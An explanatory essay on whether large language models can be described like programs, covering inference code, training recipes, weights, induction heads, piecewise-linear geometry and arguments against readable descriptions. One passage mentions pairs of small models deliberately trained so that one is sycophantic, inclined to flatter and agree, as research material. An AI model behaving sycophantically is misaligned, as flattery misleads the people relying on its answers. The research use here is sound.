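# Whether large language models can be described and reasoned about like programs

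## Deciding what counts as the source of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by running such a model repeatedly, adding one fragment each time. Engineers write a short, general program containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, but they don't write the rules by which the model prefers one continuation to another. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers using a large amount of text until the model's predictions are good.

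An ordinary program has source code, from which a person can often work out what the program will do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained neural networks, hope to write a comparable source-level description of a language model, a text in named variables and steps from which a person can work out what the model does and why. Sceptics reply that a model's outputs depend on the geometry of a space with thousands of dimensions, which no code-like text can capture. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other, because a language model already comes with several things that could count as its source.

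### How a transformer predicts a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. *An Introduction to Transformers* (Turner, 2023) describes the transformer as a network component for learning useful representations of sequences or sets of data points. Qwen3.5-0.8B, for example, is a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with roughly 0.8 billion adjustable numbers. When it is given the prompt "The cat sat on the", software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table with one row for each possible token. Each row in this model's table holds 1,024 numbers, according to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), so the prompt's five tokens become five vectors of length 1,024.

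The vectors pass through 24 layers, and each layer does two things to them. Attention moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. For the position it is working on, it takes the dot product of the query with the key at every position so far, divides by the square root of the key's length, and turns the resulting scores s into positive shares that add up to one: position j gets exp(s_j) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. The head then adds up the values in those proportions, multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the vector it started from. In this way the vector for the final "the" can pick up information from "sat" and "on". (Three quarters of the layers in this particular model use a cheaper variant of attention, with the same purpose.)

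The second part of the layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. In its simplest form, it computes h = φ(Ax + b) and then replaces x by x + Bh, where A and B are matrices, b is a vector and φ is a function with a bend in it, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Without the bend, A and B could be combined into a single matrix, and stacking such layers would add nothing. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, h has 3,584 entries in each layer.

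After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with every row of a token table, which gives one score per token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials turns the scores into probabilities. "Mat" might get a high probability. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

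The weights are the numbers that training sets, namely the entries of the token table and of all those matrices. They determine how the network transforms its input and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so they differ with every prompt. Here, a layer's activations at one position form a list of 1,024 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 1,024-dimensional space called the latent space. A neuron is one hidden unit, or one entry of h, and its activation is a single number. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is in French". The network may represent it in one neuron, along a direction that mixes many neurons, or on a curved shape.

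### What people do with source code

One way to decide what counts as source is to look at what people use source code for. In *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, Petricek (2020) borrows the physicist Percy Bridgman's idea that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations for working with it. Running a hand-written program is nearly the same operation as running a neural network, since in both cases a machine executes a long sequence of instructions on some data. The two differ in how people construct them, understand them and prove things about them.

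A few lines of Python show what is at stake:

```python
def postage(weight_kg, abroad):
    rate = 9 if abroad else 4
    if weight_kg > 20:
        rate = rate / 2
    return rate * weight_kg
```

The variables have names that connect the numbers to parcels and countries. The parts can be understood separately, so a reader can follow the line that sets the rate without thinking about the discount. A reader can also predict the result for an untried input, such as a 30 kg parcel sent abroad, which will cost 135. The text helps with finding faults too. If a customer complains that a 20 kg parcel abroad costs 180 and a 21 kg parcel only 94.50, a reader can see that the halved rate applies to the whole weight instead of only the kilos above 20. Someone can also make a targeted change, such as replacing 9 with 10, which raises the price of every parcel sent abroad and leaves domestic prices unchanged.

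These five uses (named variables, separable parts, prediction of untried inputs, location of faults, targeted changes) set a demanding standard, and real software often falls short of it. Petricek points out that understanding a very large program is already a different operation from understanding a small one. So it makes sense to ask how far each candidate source serves each use, and for which part of the system's behaviour.

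### The inference code

The most literal candidate is the code that runs the model, which can be short. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives essentially complete pseudocode in about 50 lines, and *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy*, a beginner's tutorial, gives a Python version of about the same length. Real implementations have thousands of lines. As a description of the machinery, this code serves all five uses. Its variables have names, its parts can be separated, and a programmer who finds a bug in the attention function can fix it there.

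The inference code lacks nearly everything that makes one model behave differently from another. Kundu trained four small networks to play the Atari games Breakout, Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Freeway. Each takes the console's 128 bytes of memory as input, passes them through two hidden layers of 64 units and chooses among 18 actions. Each has 13,586 weights. The code that runs the four networks is identical, down to the sizes of the matrices, so only their weights make one play Breakout and another play Freeway. Kundu also trained pairs of copies of Google's small language model Gemma 3 270M so that one in each pair was honest and the other sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter and agree. A reader could not tell from the inference code which model in a pair was the honest one.

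Settings in the inference code also affect a model's output. The temperature, for example, divides the scores before they become probabilities, so a higher value makes unlikely tokens likelier. Kundu ran the unmodified Qwen3.5-0.8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using the same weights at two temperatures. It solved 19.6% of the problems at 1.0 but only 7.8% at 0.6. This small model tends to repeat itself until it hits the limit on answer length, which happened in 80.4% of the answers at the higher temperature and 92.2% at the lower. Changing a setting in the code can therefore reduce the looping, but we can't learn from the code why this model loops more than others that run on much the same code.

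### The training code, the objective and the data

The source may instead be whatever produced the weights. The best-known name for this view comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay "Software 2.0". In his terms, Software 1.0 is code that people write, and Software 2.0 is code that an optimisation procedure writes, usually by training a neural network. Tenstorrent's *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack*, the summary of a talk, explains that developers therefore spend less effort on designing an algorithm and more on curating datasets, through which they influence the code indirectly. On this view, the source consists of the training code, the data and the objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve), and training is the compiler.

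This candidate can also be short. Karpathy's *microgpt* trains and runs a small GPT-style model in 200 lines of plain Python. *DS 6042 · Lab 02* (2026), a course handout based on it, uses a version with 4,192 weights that was trained on 32,033 first names and now generates new ones. A system that can hold a conversation takes more. Karpathy's nanochat needs about 8,000 lines, including a web interface, and about $100 of computing (Willison, 2025).

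The case for treating the training code as the source, rather than the weights it produces, goes back to Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*. They observe that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, whereas the trained network consists of millions of weights that nobody feels they understand. They explain this difference in terms of compressibility. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules suffice for unbeatable play. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go, and they argue that none of manageable length would do, because any small set would leave out a lot of information. Networks that classify photographs did not, at the time, readily shrink below about 100,000 free parameters, and even the shrunken versions were unreadable. They suggest this is because the world contains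 many facts that no formula generates, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. A network that uses such facts has to store them, but the learning rule that trains it can be short because it doesn't contain them.

The argument explains well why a trained network is big. It is less convincing as a reason to call the recipe the source, because the recipe is short only if one leaves out the data, which by their own account supply most of the information. They concede that one could read a whole image collection aloud to another person, who would still not grasp it as a whole.

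Of the five uses, the recipe is best suited to making changes. Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that normal training remains the best way to update a model, and Lillicrap and Kording similarly value learning rules for the changes they make possible. But such changes are hard to target, because new training data may also shift behaviour that nobody meant to alter. The recipe supports broad predictions, such as that a model trained on first names will produce names, but it rarely settles which of two plausible answers a model will give. It has named variables, such as the learning rate, but the finished model does not compute with them. As for faults, Petricek notes that someone knows, or once knew, why a puzzling line of ordinary code is there. Explaining a single weight would require tracing back through the whole learning process.

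### The weights as a compiled binary

Only the weights are both complete and specific to the model. Together with the inference code and its settings, they determine the probability of every possible next token for any prompt. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares them to a compiled binary, the machine-readable form of a program without the programmer's names and comments. In this comparison, the network's architecture corresponds to the processor, the activations to the program's memory while it runs, and a neuron or a direction in latent space to a variable.

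Olah uses the analogy to explain how anyone could understand a function with so many possible inputs. The number of distinct inputs grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can tabulate what a network does with each. The same is true of ordinary programs, but reverse engineers can still understand them because the code is a finite description that doesn't grow with the space of inputs. To do this, they need a way to divide the memory into variables. The statement y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight determines how strongly one activation affects another, but it is meaningless to a reader who doesn't know what the two activations represent.

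There is also no single correct way to print the weights. Kundu shuffled the hidden units of the Atari networks, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it. This changed the order of the printed numbers but not the function. Kundu checked this on 4,096 random inputs, and the outputs stayed the same to within a hundred-thousandth.

In November 2026, researchers began testing how much a reader can learn from a network's raw weights. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra the weights of small game-playing networks as plain text, and it named the games. It identified Breakout from 17,253 weights with a stated confidence of 99%. A day later Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got the right answer for three of the four games from a model on a laptop, which took between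 46 and 65 minutes for each. Goedecke was less impressed, because the inputs of these networks correspond to squares on a grid and carry labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", so three lines of Python can turn the first layer into a heatmap on which a person can almost see the paddle.

Kundu's replication removed the grid and repeated each attempt. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the company Anthropic, named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts and failed on Ms. Pac-Man every time. When it succeeded, Claude read the weights to find which of the 128 input bytes had unusually large ones, then matched several of those bytes to published memory maps of the games that it remembered. Kundu also asked for the training language of three small character-level models, after removing the parts that link the network to actual characters. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, though one model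 had been trained on Python code and another on romanised Japanese. A reader can therefore find structure in the weights but needs other information to name what it represents.

Attempts to locate faults have given similarly mixed results. The best-studied case is the looping of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Takehi and colleagues let Astra inspect the weights with Python and run the model on a limited number of practice problems. Astra traced the looping to one direction in latent space that the MLPs of layers 15 and 19 write to, and subtracted it. The edit changed 0.016% of the weights and raised the MATH-500 score from 7.9% to 48.1%. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Astra the same task three times. All three searches ended in layer 23. One changed 1,023 numbers and gained 29.45 percentage points, another changed more than a million and gained 5, and the last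 changed nearly two million and gained 27.3. In Kundu's version, Claude adjusted the output instead of the inner layers, partly by a rescaling that acts like a higher temperature and partly by altering the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning. These changes raised the score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%.

The fault in the postage program was in one place, and a reader could say why. Here, edits in three different places (layers 15 and 19 together, layer 23, and the output) suppressed the same symptom, and a successful edit did not establish which place, if any, was the cause. Maier (2026) adds in *Weight-Space Programming* that the original edit removed an obstacle and gave the model no new mathematical ability, since the same treatment did nothing for Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. In six of the 16 searches that Hu and colleagues ran across several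 benchmarks and two model sizes, Astra kept the original weights because it could not confirm an improvement. Targeted changes to weights are therefore possible and sometimes have striking results, but people and models find them largely by trial and error. Goedecke compares the practice to patching a compiled binary, impressive work that nobody would choose to do if they had the source.

### A description recovered from the weights

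The remaining candidate is a source-level description that a reverse engineer works out from the weights and checks against the running network. Small pieces of such descriptions exist. For example, many transformers contain induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If the text contains A B and later A again, they make the model more likely to predict B. A head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before. At the second A, a head in a later layer attends to the position whose recorded previous token is A, and copies the token there, which is B.

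This is a description with a named variable ("previous token") and separable steps. An engineer can use it to predict what the network will tend to do with a new string of nonsense characters, and to find which heads to alter if the copying goes wrong. It can also be recovered without running the network. In the same 15 runs in which Claude answered "English" every time, it picked out the strongest induction head every time from the weights alone. Kundu confirmed the choices by feeding the full models random characters repeated twice. Claude also named some heads that scored below the threshold. Within its narrow scope, the description still serves all five uses, which neither the weights nor the training recipe does for any part of the model's behaviour. Researchers have also extracted whole programs from very small transformers.

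People disagree about whether descriptions like that of the induction head can extend to the rest of a large model, but not seriously about what the inference code, the training recipe and the weights are each good for. Lillicrap and Kording thought such an extension might be possible. They imagined an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks, and proposed testing its usefulness by whether people could use it to write high-level code that directly constructs a strong network, for Go say, with no learning procedure. Something close to this has since happened on a small scale. Claude wrote all the weights of a 1.48-million-weight network for Go on a 9×9 board, without training it or running it once, and in Kundu's matches the network won between 85% and 94% of its games against each of three trained networks. The opponents were weak (a simple hand-written bot won 42% of its games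 against the largest), and Claude had set all but one or two percent of the weights to zero. More importantly, as Maier says of the similar network that Astra wrote, this is compiling, in which the model designs a program and expresses it in weights. Understanding a trained network requires the reverse, getting from weights that no one designed to a program that may or may not exist.

Whether a language model can feasibly be described like a program depends partly on how long the description may be. Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding requires a compact description, at least so far, and conclude that no compact description can work in a domain as untidy as the world. Olah expects a long description, but he points out that a compiled operating system is enormous too, and that people often come to understand such things eventually. He thinks they can do so because memory divides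 into variables that can be understood separately. A program written as one giant function would be hard to follow, but he calls the prospect of a program with no coherent variables in its memory "terrifying". If he is right, the source of a language model could be a vast text, mostly about particular things such as balloons, that anyone could consult without reading all of it.

Olah's condition is hard to meet because many neurons, the obvious candidates for variables, respond to several seemingly unrelated things. This may be because networks store more features than they have neurons, a hypothesis called superposition. The word "feature" is also hard to define. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then a detector for "car or cat" is as good a variable as a detector for cars. Olah finds this unsatisfactory and would rather define features as the independent units into which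 a representation decomposes. According to the objection from geometry, such units need not exist. On this view, a point's position in latent space determines the output as a whole, and dividing the space into named variables discards what the network was using.

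## Following one output through the local geometry of the latent space

The objection from geometry is that no text can describe what a large network does, because the network uses too many different matrices for anyone to list. The premises are mostly true for networks whose neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs) and need amending for current language models, but the conclusion does not follow in either case. The objection is most exact for ReLU networks. Near almost any input, such a network acts as one linear map, which multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. (Mathematicians call a map with an added vector affine, but much of the literature calls it linear.) If the input moves far enough, a different matrix takes over.

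### Why a ReLU network is piecewise linear

The simplest bent function that an MLP can use is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A neuron in the first layer applies it to z = w·x + b, where x is the input. The inputs for which z is zero form a flat boundary, which is a line if x has two dimensions, a plane if it has three and a hyperplane if it has more. On one side of the boundary the neuron is on and passes z through unchanged. On the other it is off and outputs zero, as if its row were missing from the weight matrix.

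Once we know which neurons are on, the network only multiplies by fixed matrices and adds fixed vectors. Let D₁ be a matrix that keeps the first-layer neurons that are on and sets the others to zero, and let D₂ do the same for the second layer. The first layer then computes D₁(A₁x + b₁), and the second computes D₂(A₂D₁(A₁x + b₁) + b₂). Multiplying this out gives a single matrix and a single vector that apply to every input with the same on/off pattern. Those inputs form a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that, for a network with N hidden neurons, 2N linear inequalities define this polytope. Anyone with the weights can therefore write an exact formula for what the network does around a chosen input, along with the exact limits within which the formula holds.

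Neighbouring on/off patterns sometimes produce the same map, so a linear region can contain several patterns. Papers differ on how to count these regions. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in use. They illustrate the difference with a network of six hidden neurons that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). It has seven regions if each on/off pattern counts as one, but only three if the regions are defined by the function alone.

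### A network with ten weights

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks meant as test cases for people who hope to understand language models completely. One of the networks has ten weights. Its task is to give the position (0 or 1) of the second-largest number in a list of two, which is the smaller number.

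The network takes in the numbers x₀ and x₁ one after the other and updates two neurons, a and b, each time. It then computes one score (or logit) for each position, and the higher score is its answer. By studying the trained network, ARC found a set of weights that solves the task perfectly, in which every weight is +1 or −1:

```
after x₀:   a  = ReLU(x₀)             b  = ReLU(−x₀)
after x₁:   a′ = ReLU(−a + b + x₁)    b′ = ReLU(a − b − x₁)
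scores:     s₀ = a′ − b′              s₁ = b′ − a′
```

Three inputs show how it works.

| Input (x₀, x₁) | (a, b) | Sums before the second ReLU | (a′, b′) | Scores (s₀, s₁) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | (2, 0) | (3, −3) | (3, 0) | (3, −3) | position 0 |
| (5, 2) | (5, 0) | (−3, 3) | (0, 3) | (−3, 3) | position 1 |
| (−1, 2) | (0, 1) | (3, −3) | (3, 0) | (3, −3) | position 0 |

Each of these inputs switches on a different combination of neurons. For (2, 5), a and a′ are on, so a = x₀ and s₀ = a′ = x₁ − x₀. For (5, 2), a and b′ are on, so s₀ = −b′ = −(x₀ − x₁) = x₁ − x₀. For (−1, 2), b and a′ are on, so b = −x₀ and s₀ = a′ = b + x₁ = x₁ − x₀. A fourth pattern occurs when x₀ is negative and x₁ is lower still. In every pattern, s₀ = x₁ − x₀ and s₁ = x₀ − x₁.

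This is because a holds the positive part of x₀ and b holds the size of the negative part, so a − b always equals x₀. The second step subtracts this from x₁ and splits the result in the same way, and the output weights recombine the two parts. The description "store x₀ and subtract it from x₁" therefore covers all four patterns. Someone who knew only the four separate derivations would have an exact account of the network but could miss that this one description covers them all.

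In the version that ARC trained, rescaling the neurons, which doesn't change the function, turns the two input weights into +1 and −1, but the connections between a and b keep uneven sizes. The weight from each neuron to itself lies between −1 and 0, and the weight from each neuron to the other is at least 1. When x₀ is positive, a′ is on whenever x₁ is greater than p·x₀, and b′ is on whenever x₁ is less than r·x₀, where p is at most 1 and r is at least 1. Both are on when x₁ lies between p·x₀ and r·x₀, which adds a thin wedge around the line x₀ = x₁ in the plane of possible inputs. A similar wedge appears for negative x₀, so the trained network has six regions, compared with four in the handcrafted one, where p = r = 1 and there are no wedges.

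In each region the difference between the scores, s₁ − s₀, has the form c₀x₀ − c₁x₁, with both coefficients positive. In the four regions where only one of a′ and b′ is on, the signs of the weights and the positions of the boundaries guarantee the right answer. In the two wedges the network is right everywhere only if c₀ and c₁ are equal, and training made them equal to within about one part in 2,048. The line where the scores tie is therefore tilted slightly from the line x₀ = x₁, and the network gives wrong answers only in the slivers between the two lines. If x₀ and x₁ come from a standard normal distribution, the slivers contain about one input in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured.

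ARC reasonably considers this a full understanding of the network. A few calculations on the weights show that the network nearly always succeeds, and they show where and how often it fails. Estimating such a small error rate by random sampling would take tens of thousands of inputs. But the explanation depends on checking the regions one by one, and ARC says it would not accept the same procedure as an explanation of a much deeper network.

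### How the regions multiply

Each new layer can divide every region that the earlier layers made. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) expresses this as a recurrence, in which the number of regions after a layer is the total number of pieces into which the new boundaries divide the previous layer's regions. If every region splits into at least C pieces at each layer, there are at least C^ν regions after ν layers.

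Two neurons per layer are enough to show the effect. The function f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. It folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretches it back to its full length. If a second layer applies the same function to the output of the first, the graph has four straight pieces, and a third layer makes eight. Ten layers, with 20 neurons in total, produce 1,024 pieces, and fifty layers, with 100 neurons, produce more than a thousand trillion. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves more generally that the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with their width.

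Ordinary networks usually have far fewer linear regions than the maximum possible. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) observes that exponential growth in the number of regions requires very special choices of weights, and that in a network with a single input, each neuron adds only a constant number of regions on average. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, extended the analysis to networks with n inputs and N neurons. With random weights, these networks typically have no more than about Nⁿ/n! on/off patterns, however the neurons are arranged in layers. They also trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and counted the patterns on flat two-dimensional slices through the space of images. The count started near N²/2, which is 1,800 for a network with three layers of 20 neurons, and changed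 little during training. It stayed in that range even when the networks were trained to memorise random data, where more regions would have helped.

These results undermine the usual claim that the number of regions grows explosively with depth, but they don't help much with listing the regions of a network the size of a language model, because the number of inputs, n, is now the exponent. A plain ReLU network with 1,024 inputs and 86,016 neurons, the number in Qwen3.5-0.8B's MLPs, illustrates the problem. If every combination of neurons being on or off occurred, the number of patterns would have about 25,900 digits. Hanin and Rolnick's formula reduces this to about 2,400 digits.

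Even counting the regions is hard. Stargalla and colleagues show that, if a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, no method can count them exactly in a reasonable time for every network, even with a single hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard just to decide whether a network has more than one region. These are worst-case results, so a particular network may be easy to analyze. A network with only one region computes a single linear function, which has a very short description, yet in the worst case it is hard to discover that the network has only one region. This weakens the argument from geometry, because it shows that the difficulty of finding a description is little evidence about whether one exists.

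### Regions as units of meaning

In 2022 some interpretability researchers hoped to make the regions the basic units of description because of a problem with directions in latent space. If a direction stands for a feature, making the activation larger without changing its direction should only make the feature stronger. Black, Sharkey and colleagues tested this on the image classifier InceptionV1 in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). When they scaled up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, the classifier's output changed to cheetah. A larger activation crosses the thresholds of later neurons, so a different linear map applies to it.

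The "polytope lens" is a proposal to keep track of those thresholds by giving each polytope a code, with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The codes of two polytopes that share a side differ in one digit, and their linear maps will be similar as long as no single neuron has unusually large weights. The proposed unit of meaning is therefore a group of neighbouring polytopes with similar codes, which avoids having to consider every polytope separately.

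Black and colleagues tested three predictions. They expected small areas of latent space to have a single meaning even where a neuron or direction has several, and this mostly held. When they grouped similar activations in InceptionV1 and the small language model GPT-2, most groups had one recognisable subject, such as strings of DNA letters or a particular emotional state. They could also find meaningful groups using only the on/off codes, after throwing away the sizes of the activations. (GPT-2 uses a smooth function in place of the ReLU, so its polytopes are an approximation.)

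They also expected the boundaries to be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This was true of the trained classifier but not of an untrained one. The difference was small but statistically very clear, and it grew towards the output. The third prediction, that scaling an activation would change the classifier's answer where it crossed many boundaries, was only partly right. The dense boundaries lay between the original activation and zero, but scaling an activation up often changed the answer where there were few boundaries.

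In one check, Black and colleagues used a standard method to find directions that account for much of the activity in a layer of GPT-2. Most of these directions kept one meaning across many polytopes, which counts against treating each polytope as unrelated to the others. The maps on either side of a boundary evidently have a lot in common, as a description in terms of a limited number of features would require. But they acknowledge that their approach, though more complete in a sense, had not yet let them break a network down into features that a person can understand independently. They were also unsure whether its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

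### An exact linear map for one prompt

Language models in current use aren't piecewise linear, so the argument needs a different starting point for them. Many replace the ReLU with a smooth curve such as Swish, which multiplies z by a number that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as z increases. A Swish neuron has no threshold at which it turns on, and no part of its graph is exactly straight. Even with ReLUs, a model with attention wouldn't be piecewise linear, because attention multiplies values that depend on the input by shares that also depend on the input. Normalisation, which keeps the size of the vectors under control, isn't piecewise linear either, because it divides each vector by a measure of its own size.

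Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, nevertheless produces an exact linear map for any particular prompt. Each operation in these models has the form A(x)·x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input x. In Swish, A(x) is the multiplier between 0 and 1. In normalisation it is the division by the vector's size, and in attention it is the set of shares. Golden runs the model on the prompt, freezes all of these at the values they take, and treats only the remaining x as a variable, which makes the whole computation linear. The software that computes derivatives for training can then work out the overall matrices, one for each token of the prompt. Multiplying each token's starting vector by its matrix and adding up the results gives the model's final vector.

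The reconstruction is nearly exact, with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in double precision for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion weights. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), reported errors of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and included a compressed Llama model with 70 billion weights.

Any matrix can be broken down into separate channels, each of which measures how far the input points in one direction and produces a proportional amount of output in one direction. The ratio between the two is the channel's strength, or singular value. Golden estimates how many channels matter by adding up the squares of their strengths and dividing by the square of the largest. The result, called the stable rank, is 1 if there is only one channel and 1,000 if a thousand channels are equally strong. Across 100 short phrases, the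 matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, although the full matrix in the Llama model is 3,072 by 3,072. For later tokens, the stable rank was higher in Qwen than in Llama. The matrix that maps the input to a given layer also tended to have a lower stable rank at later layers.

Some of the strongest channels also correspond to recognisable words. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The input directions of its strongest channels lie close to the vectors for "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and to others with no clear connection to the prompt. The output directions correspond to possible continuations such as "most" and "first". Qwen 3 14B continues the same prompt with "only". Its output directions are unintelligible in the early layers, but from about layer 25 they correspond to words about bridges, highways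 and exits, and "only" becomes prominent later.

Golden also ran a small pilot test of whether the matrices can affect the model's output on other prompts. Golden took the matrix for "The Golden Gate" at a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B, applied it to the prompt "Here is a painting of the", and mixed the result into the model's activations. The model then described a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. This is some evidence that the matrix contains usable information about the bridge and doesn't merely reproduce one output.

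An exact match at a single input is a weak result on its own, because for any nonzero input vector and any output vector, it is easy to write down a matrix that turns one into the other. Golden's matrices deserve attention because they come from the model's own weights and frozen multipliers, but they hold only at the exact prompt that produced them. For example, a single Swish neuron with z = 2 has a multiplier of 0.88, so it outputs 1.76. If z rises to 3, the frozen version gives 2.64 but the real neuron gives 2.86. Even at z = 2, the frozen version has a slope of 0.88, while the true slope is 1.09. So these matrices don't approximate the model's behaviour around the prompt the way a tangent approximates a curve. The published paper calls the model "pointwise" linear, whereas the earlier version called it locally linear, and explains that the matrices become extremely different a short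 distance away.

Golden points out that distance may matter less than it seems, because real prompts consist of whole tokens rather than points between them. But listing the maps then becomes harder, because each prompt needs its own set of matrices, and for an eight-token prompt in Llama 3.2 3B that set contains about 75 million numbers. The matrices also can't help anyone predict the model's answer to a new prompt, because computing them requires running the model on that prompt first. Golden hopes that people will compute them for many prompts and find patterns across contexts, which would then provide the explanation.

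### What program branches have in common with linear regions

Ordinary programs also apply different formulas to different inputs. The postage function from earlier has two conditions, so it has four paths. Parcels of up to 20 kg cost 4 times their weight within the country and 9 times abroad, and above 20 kg these rates halve to 2 and 4.5. Someone who examined only a 30 kg parcel going abroad could work out that the price near that point, such as at 29 kg or 31 kg, is exactly 4.5 times the weight. But they would have to read the conditions that connect the paths to learn that 4.5 is half of 9, that the halving starts above 20 kg, and that domestic rates halve too.

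The number of paths can also be far greater than the length of the program. The folding network with fifty layers has more than a thousand trillion linear pieces, and yet this function describes it completely for inputs between 0 and 1:

```python
def fold(x, times=50):
    for _ in range(times):
        x = 2 * x if x < 0.5 else 2 - 2 * x
    return x
```

Every premise of the argument from geometry is true of this network. It acts as one linear map near almost any input, the map changes from region to region, and nobody could list all the regions. Yet a few lines of code are enough to explain what the network does and why. So these premises alone can't show that a network has no short description. They show only that such a description can't be a list of regions.

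A sceptic can fairly object that the fold and postage functions are readable because a person designed them. In the postage function, a condition such as "heavier than 20 kg" refers to one named quantity. The boundary of a trained neuron usually depends on a weighted mixture of all its inputs, and training puts it wherever that improves the predictions. A language model might therefore be a collection of special cases, like a postage function with a separate tariff for every parcel. This is possible, but the number of regions is not enough to show it, because the claim is about how the regions relate to one another.

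The limited evidence suggests that the regions are related. The same weights produce all of them, so their linear maps are not independent, and the directions that Black and colleagues found in GPT-2 kept their meaning across many polytopes. This doesn't guarantee that there is a readable description at some level between the weights, which are finite but unreadable, and the list of regions. ARC could not rely on brute force alone even for a network with 32 weights, and it has failed to fully understand one with 432.

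In the ten-weight network, at least, the geometry complements a readable description. "Choose the smaller number" is a good but slightly inaccurate description of the trained version, and the six regions show exactly where it is wrong.

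## Judging the arguments that no readable description can exist

"No text can describe a language model" could mean that no description exists, that no short one exists, or that no description a human could follow exists. Each claim needs its own evidence, but in several well-known arguments the evidence supports one claim and the conclusion is another.

The claim that no description exists is false if taken literally, because a model's weights and inference code are a finite text made of discrete symbols. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, this text is about 1.6 gigabytes long if each weight takes 16 bits. It isn't a source-level description, but any argument against readable descriptions that also rules out this text must contain an error.

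### Expert systems and the limits of rules

The boldest argument is about expert systems, which dominated AI in the 1980s. These were programs made of if-then rules that engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a large language model. Then some set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input.
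2. A set of human-readable rules is equivalent to an expert system.
3. Expert systems are strictly weaker than large language models.
4. So no such set of rules can cover everything the model does, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that a model's valuable capabilities are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture.

"Expert system" changes meaning between the second step and the third. In the second, it covers every readable set of rules, including those nobody has written, but the evidence for the third comes only from rules that people managed to write. In 1990, the same reasoning would have led to the conclusion that no program could ever play Go as well as a professional, because every Go program is a set of instructions and the Go programs of the time were much weaker than professionals. But DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

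If Cheng answered that AlphaGo's instructions aren't readable, the argument would need a reason to think that readable rules are limited in what they can do. The history of expert systems is weak evidence for that, because the engineers who built them relied on specialists to explain what they knew, and specialists often couldn't. A reverse engineer can instead measure every activation in a working model and change it to see what happens. *Reading Made-Up Minds*, a personal essay on interpretability, describes a similar mistake by older critics of neural networks. They started from the claim that nobody can write the weights by hand, which is close to true for large networks, and concluded without argument that nobody can understand them.

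Cheng gives a further reason, using the story of a cook in the *Zhuangzi*, a classic of Chinese philosophy, who carves an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones. The gap depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used, which depends on the earlier angle of his wrist. Cheng accepts at one point that a thick enough manual could cover every case in theory, though not in practice, but later argues that the knowledge can't be written down even in principle because these factors continuously depend on one another.

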